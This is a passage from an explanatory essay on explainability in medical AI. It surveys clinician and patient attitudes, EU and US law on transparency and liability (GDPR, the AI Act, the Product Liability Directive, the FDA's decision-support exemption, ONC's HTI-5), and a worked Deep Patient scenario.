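An institutional explanation would have covered the first three. It couldn't have shown her what her own prediction was based on, which is the kind of reason Bjerring and Busch think patients need. It also might not have made her doctors less pushy. She was weighing the misery of more chemotherapy against a longer life, and no fact about the system could settle that.

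*The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* (2024) calls for both thorough validation in real clinics and practical explanations that are incomplete but help a doctor and patient decide together. An incomplete explanation can still mislead them, as the formula for the toy network did, so doctors would need to know what it leaves out.

### Where clinicians think responsibility lies

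Clinicians often feel that they will have to answer for whatever an AI system does. Mansi and Riedl interviewed 10 physicians for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025). They write that physicians are, and feel, ethically, professionally and legally responsible for what happens to patients, and that physicians protect patients from harmful AI output.

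Mingels and Penders (2026) describe a different attitude in the Netherlands. They reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts, and found that people largely left trust and accountability to institutions. Yet the clinicians reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors when using these systems. The two accounts are compatible, because a doctor may let her hospital decide whether a system is safe and still have to face the patient when it fails.

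The Dutch clinicians also wanted different information from the experts, who emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and what to do about it. In the missed cancer case, "consider an ultrasound if the tissue is very dense" would have been more useful to the radiologist than an AUC. With only eight people in each group, the interviews can't show how common these views are.

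Hospitals may also be expecting clinicians to supervise AI systems without preparing them to do so. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reports on a West Health-Gallup Center survey of 1,007 American clinicians. In the past year, 89% had used AI at work, but only 20% had received any formal training in it.

### What clinicians and patients want explained

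Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis. The physicians rated a box drawn around the finding, together with a written report, above the other kinds of explanation tested. But across all the kinds of explanation, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses, so doctors can value explanations and still trust a
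 wrong diagnosis that comes with one.

The demand for explanation also depends on the decision. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a nurse said that a system needs less explanation when it assigns a patient to a bed than when it diagnoses pneumonia in a patient who might have another lung disease. Another thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff because they were still learning.

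Doctors and patients may prefer different explanations, according to *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a November news report about a study that used clinical scenarios. The difference is narrower than the headline suggests, since physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms. But the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe how changing some of the input would have changed the output. *Imaginative Thought* gives the example of a bank customer who learns that she would have got a loan if she had asked for $2,000 less.

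Counterfactuals may appeal to patients because they suggest what someone could have done differently. But a counterfactual describes only how the model's score would change, so a lower score at a lower weight wouldn't show how much losing weight would reduce a woman's real risk of diabetes. The causes and mechanisms that both groups valued are even harder to provide, because an opaque system trained on old records doesn't contain an account of how a disease develops.

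### How the question changes the answer

In the second West Health-Gallup survey, 5,330 American adults said how comfortable they would be with AI in their own care. The table shows the share who were comfortable with each arrangement.

| Who decides | Reviewing images | Choosing medication |
|---|---|---|
| AI, but a doctor can override it | 53% | 49% |
| A doctor, with some help from AI | 52% | 45% |
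| AI, with no doctor involved | 13% | 11% |

People were about as comfortable with AI deciding as with a doctor deciding, as long as a doctor could step in. When the question was about diagnosis and treatment in general, 56% accepted AI decisions that a doctor could override, while only 9% wanted AI to decide without a doctor's review. Yet both descriptions could fit a clinic whose doctors can override the system but rarely look at its decisions. Most patients might approve of that clinic under the first description and reject it under the second. The two questions also measure different things, since people can be comfortable with something they wouldn't choose.

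The figure behind Thompson's headline doesn't support its claim that patients are more comfortable than doctors. Only 36% of doctors thought that most of their patients would be comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could override, but the doctors were guessing about their patients rather than reporting their own comfort. The figure also isn't directly comparable with the 56%. If 56% of people are comfortable overall, many doctors could have patients who are slightly more cautious than average, and those doctors would be right to say that most of their patients are not comfortable.

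*Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* shows that the same people can rank ways of making a clinical decision differently depending on whether they are asked about trust or preference. Patients read scenarios in which a doctor decided alone, used a conventional risk score or used AI. They trusted the doctor working alone most and the doctor using AI least, but they preferred the doctor using the risk score. They were also more likely to act on that doctor's advice than on advice from the doctor using AI. A hospital could cite the answers about trust to argue against using any tool, or the answers about preference to argue for a risk score.

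The study suggests, as a hypothesis that needs testing, that patients may be wary of the label "AI". The results may therefore reflect that wariness rather than a preference for readable models, although a risk score is usually easier to follow than a neural network. A fairer test of readability would describe two AI systems, one readable and one opaque, and keep everything else the same.

Two British citizens' juries weighed accuracy against explanation in healthcare and other settings. In each, a small group of members of the public heard evidence and discussed the question before giving its view. Van der Veer and colleagues reported the results in 2021, and Blackman and Veerapen cite them as evidence that the public trusts accurate medical systems more than understandable ones.

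That supports London's priorities, but it doesn't show that people are indifferent to explanations. Someone who would give up an explanation for a more accurate diagnosis may still want an explanation when it doesn't reduce accuracy. A juror thinking about patients in general may answer differently from a woman who has just learned that a system missed her cancer.

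## What the law requires

Neither the European Union nor the United States bars doctors from using an opaque model. Most of their rules require makers to describe a system in general, including its purpose, test results and known weaknesses. A maker can do this without knowing how the system reached any particular result. Only a few rules entitle a patient to an explanation of her own result, and those rules don't cover most medical decisions.

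### Data protection in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to giving patients a right to an explanation. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes without real human involvement if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. If such a decision uses health data, the person must have explicitly consented, or a law must permit it for reasons of substantial public interest. Article 15 lets them ask whoever controls the data for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

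Lawyers long disagreed about whether that phrase covers a person's own result or only a general description of the system. The main ruling is *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), known as the Dun & Bradstreet case, from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. One Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer meaningful information, and another asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice.

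The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand either. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different data. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

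A hospital can give this kind of explanation for an opaque model by changing a patient's data, running the model again and reporting the new score. But the words "actually applied" seem to require that the explanation be faithful to the model. The formula B − D, which matched the toy network for three of the four kinds of patient, would misinform a patient of the fourth kind about how the network treated her data. The Court did not decide whether an approximate explanation can ever be enough.

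The larger limit is that Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If a doctor examines the patient and decides for herself, the patient can still ask for a copy of their data, including the score, but probably can't insist on the logic behind it. A doctor who merely signs off on scores is a harder case. In an earlier ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated a score as a decision in itself if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering or ending a contract, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. The same reasoning could apply to a clinic that nearly always follows a model, but the ruling was about contracts, not treatment.

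### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on makers of "high-risk" systems. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs approval from an independent body under the EU's medical device rules, and the Act classifies AI that needs such approval as high-risk. A hospital that builds a system for its own patients, as Mount Sinai did, may avoid the high-risk category, because the device rules exempt some in-house products from outside approval.

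Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The maker must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may be unsafe and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. In the missed cancer case, the maker would probably have had to publish the system's 70% detection rate for very dense breasts as well as the average.

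On the more natural reading of "interpret", a maker can comply by telling doctors what a score of 0.8 means, such as how many patients with that score fell ill. A stricter reading would mean that users must be able to find out why the system gave a result. But the same article requires information about a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which suggests that some lawful systems won't have that ability.

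Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. This doesn't solve the reconciliation problem that Hatherley and colleagues describe, because a doctor who is free to override an alarm may still have no basis for deciding whether to do so.

Only Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation of an individual decision. They can ask whoever used the system what role it played and what the main elements of the decision were. But this right covers only uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. The list includes deciding who is eligible for public healthcare and sorting emergency patients by urgency, but not ordinary diagnosis or treatment. A woman could therefore have a right to an explanation if an AI system helped an authority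 refuse her a place in a public programme, but not if it helped her doctor recommend a double mastectomy.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet to medical devices. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the law firm CMS. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that a system already on the market by the relevant date will have to comply only if its design changes substantially afterwards. The amendment does not define "substantially", so it is unclear whether retraining a model on new patients would count.

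### Compensation for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It expressly treats software as a product. An injured patient normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused the harm. She does not have to show that the maker was careless.

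With an opaque model, she might never manage this. The directive therefore lets a court presume the defect, the causal link or both, if two conditions hold:

1. Proving the point would be excessively difficult for her, especially because of technical or scientific complexity.
2. She shows that the product was probably defective, or that the defect probably caused her injury, depending on what she needs to prove.

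The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who could prove a causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. A claimant can also ask the court to order the maker to disclose evidence. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.

The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions, but opacity makes this harder because the maker may be unable to explain the model's score. Good test records would help, as would rerunning the model on altered versions of the patient's file. The directive thus permits opaque models but makes it riskier to sell one without thorough testing.

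A maker can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence would be hard to use for a network that detects chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs, because researchers have warned about that shortcut since 2018.

The directive covers makers, including a hospital that develops software for its own use. National law still governs claims against doctors for careless treatment. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

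### The American test of independent review

In the United States, whether doctors can review a program's reasoning helps determine whether the FDA regulates it at all. Congress exempted some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device in 2016, through the 21st Century Cures Act, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes. To qualify, a program must meet four criteria, of which Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reproduces the last three:

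1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

A program that fails any of these is a device, which the FDA regulates. An opaque model that fails the fourth isn't banned, but its maker may have to convince the FDA that it is safe and effective, as makers of opaque imaging systems have done many times.

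The FDA's advice on meeting the fourth criterion is mostly about the system as a whole, although the criterion seems to require reasons in each case. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the agency recommends that makers state the software's intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. A maker could provide all of this for Deep Patient, but it is doubtful that a doctor could then review the basis for one patient's score, as the statute describes.

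The FDA issued its latest guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a new version on 29 January. Before January, the FDA treated software for urgent decisions as automatically outside the exemption. According to the National Law Review, it has removed most of that language but will consider both urgency and the degree of automation when judging whether a doctor can review the advice. A doctor with two minutes to act can't study the basis of a recommendation, however readable the model is. The guidance describes the FDA's current thinking and does not bind makers or courts.

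This arrangement gives makers a reason to build models that doctors can review, since those models may avoid FDA oversight altogether. But the four criteria don't require a model to be accurate, and the first Epic sepsis model showed that a fairly simple model can perform badly.

For the machine learning devices it regulates, the FDA published voluntary transparency principles in 2024 with the Canadian and British regulators. They call for clear information about a device's use, development and performance, and about its logic "when available", a qualification that allows for devices whose logic nobody can describe.

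### The label that the US withdrew

Until recently, American hospitals could also rely on a rule about patient-record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software, and hospitals need a certified product to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments. From January 2025, developers that supplied a predictive tool with certified software had to give users 31 "source attributes". These covered who built and funded the tool, what data trained it, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes.

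The label described the tool but did not explain any patient's score, so opaque models could comply. The official text, ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), let developers mark certain items as unavailable, including the results of external validation. A developer of Deep Patient could therefore have met the rule by disclosing that nobody had tested it at another hospital. That disclosure would still have been useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy it.

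ONC proposed withdrawing the label in December 2025 as part of its HTI-5 package. It received more than 6,400 comments, and TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked it to keep the requirements for decision-support tools. ONC dropped many of the proposed cuts but went ahead with withdrawing the label. The final rule appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, according to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). The rule also ends the requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools.

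Hospitals that still want the information will have to ask for it in their contracts. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that ONC may revisit AI oversight in a later rule, but it is unclear whether that rule would restore any duty to disclose.

A federal nondiscrimination rule still requires hospitals and other providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision-support tools use race, sex, age or similar characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule applies whether or not the FDA regulates the tool, but it doesn't require anyone to explain a tool's score.

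### Malpractice

An American patient who sues a doctor for malpractice has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent doctor would have done, and that this injured the patient. The court judges the doctor's decision, not how the model works. A doctor who follows wrong AI advice and gives an unusual treatment therefore risks liability, and she will find it harder to defend herself if she can't say what the advice was based on. The law generally protects a doctor who ignores correct advice and gives the usual treatment, but that could change if using AI for a particular task became part of the standard of care.

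Jurors may see things differently. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor's decision in a hypothetical case. Participants judged doctors who followed an AI system's advice to give standard care more favorably than those who rejected it. Rejecting advice to give unusual care did not similarly protect doctors.

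*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) found that mock jurors were more likely to blame a radiologist for missing an abnormality if an AI system had flagged it. Telling jurors how often the system raised false alarms tended to reduce this effect. Good data on the system's errors may therefore help protect a radiologist who dismisses an alarm, even if nobody can explain the alarm. Both studies used short written cases and people who were not real jurors, so actual trials could turn out differently.

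Patients can also sue the maker, but American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, and the US has no general equivalent of the EU's presumptions for complex technology. The Supreme Court has barred most state-law claims against makers of devices that went through the FDA's strictest review, but has allowed such claims for devices authorised through the 510(k) route, which most AI devices have used.

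### A modern Deep Patient in Vienna and New York

Suppose a company sells an updated Deep Patient to hospitals in Vienna and New York. It still produces scores from unnamed features, and in both cities it flags the 22-year-old woman who saw her doctor about poor sleep. As before, one in nine of the people it flags will be diagnosed with schizophrenia within a year.

| Rule | Who owes whom | What they owe | Can the opaque system comply? |
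|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Hospital to patient | An account of her own result, if no person really decided | Probably, by testing how changes to her data affect it |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (from August 2028) | Maker to hospital and doctors | An account of the system, and a design that people can oversee | Probably, with good instructions and test results |
| AI Act, Article 86 | User of the system to the person affected | An account of the decision | Not applicable to a diagnosis |
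| Product Liability Directive | Maker to injured patient | Compensation, and evidence if a court orders it | Yes, but opacity makes a claim harder to defend |
| Cures Act exemption | Maker to doctor | The basis of the recommendations | Probably not, so the FDA would regulate it |
| ONC's label (until 28 December 2026) | Developer of the record software to its users | An account of the system | Yes, if the developer supplies the tool |
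| US nondiscrimination rule | Hospital to patients | Reasonable efforts to prevent discrimination | Yes, but race as an input needs attention |
| US malpractice law | Doctor to patient | Competent care | Yes, if the doctor has her own grounds for acting |

In Vienna, the doctor sends the woman to a psychiatrist, who examines her and decides she needs no treatment. People made these decisions, so she probably has no right to learn why the system flagged her. Suppose instead that she takes a stimulant for attention problems, and the hospital's software automatically cancels the prescription because stimulants can trigger psychosis. Because the software uses health data, the cancellation is probably unlawful unless she has explicitly consented or a specific law permits it. In either case, she can ask how the system used her data.

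The hospital might reply that her score would have stayed below the cut-off without the quetiapine she took for sleep. But Deep Patient's encoders can fill in a missing drug from related records, so to answer honestly, the hospital might have to describe the effect of removing a whole group of those records.

If a doctor in Vienna instead gave her an antipsychotic and it harmed her, her claim against the system's maker would depend largely on what the maker had promised. A system that is wrong about eight of the nine people it flags is not necessarily defective if its instructions clearly state this and require a psychiatrist to confirm the risk. Her better claim would then be against the doctor. If the maker had claimed that half of the alarms were correct, she could use the hospital's records to argue that the system was probably defective, without having to explain how it works internally.

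In New York, the company would probably need the FDA's authorisation before selling the system. It could try to qualify for the exemption by listing the diagnoses and drugs that contributed most to each score. The FDA would have to decide whether a post hoc list lets a doctor review the real basis of the score. The exemption has no explicit test of whether such a list accurately reflects how the system produced the score.

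The hospital would also have to look at race, which was one of the original Deep Patient's inputs. Researchers have repeatedly found that American doctors diagnose schizophrenia more often in Black patients than in White patients, and attribute part of the difference to misdiagnosis. A model that predicts diagnoses accurately would reproduce those mistakes. The hospital could discover this by comparing the scores with independent psychiatric assessments, much as a comparison with actual illness would expose the program that predicted cost instead. Deleting race from the inputs might not solve the problem, because other items in the file correlate with it.

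If her New York doctor prescribed an antipsychotic based on the score alone, he would struggle to defend himself in a malpractice case. If he ignored the alarm and she later became psychotic and hurt herself, a lawyer could use the record of it against him. His safest course is to examine her and write down the reasons for his decision.

### Should the law require explanations?

The best argument for a legal duty to explain individual results is that patients need explanations to contest mistakes about themselves. Suppose a clerk enters another patient's antipsychotic in the 22-year-old's file. The model could pass every validation test and still give her a false alarm. If she learned that the drug had raised her score, she could point out that she never took it. The GDPR's right of access has a similar purpose, since it helps people check the data that others hold about them.

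Another argument is that hospitals differ in bargaining power. A large hospital can refuse to buy a tool unless the maker discloses how it works, but a small one may have to accept whatever its records supplier offers. Hospital and clinician groups made a version of this argument against HTI-5, warning that it would leave them to vet AI systems without standard information. The argument strongly supports a duty to describe the system. It gives less support to a duty to explain each score, because a small hospital might lack the expertise to check the explanations.

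ONC justified dropping the label partly by saying that clinicians rarely opened it during care. Nonalgorithmic replies that the label's main readers were the hospital staff who buy tools and monitor their safety. The reply is convincing, because a committee that reads a label once can keep a bad tool away from thousands of patients. Low use during care would be a better objection to requiring an explanation for every result, since those explanations are meant to be read during care.

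Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. An inspector can check whether a maker reported the right sensitivity, but researchers have not agreed on a test of whether an explanation of a single score is faithful to the model. Until they do, a maker could satisfy the law with any plausible-looking heat map, and doctors might trust it more because the law required it. Babic and colleagues also warned that such a mandate could push accurate models off the market.

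Records of a system's mistakes sometimes reveal more than explanations could. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, has been testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests the AI had not approved (22 of every 38). A patient could not have learned this from even a perfectly faithful explanation of her own refusal.

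Legislators could limit the duty to explain to statements that someone can check. A hospital would have to tell a patient which of her records the system used, whether a specific correction would change the result, and how often the system is wrong about people like her. Makers of opaque models could supply this information, and an inspector could rerun the model to check it. The law still couldn't make the hospital tell her whether the pattern behind her score had anything to do with schizophrenia, because nobody knows.
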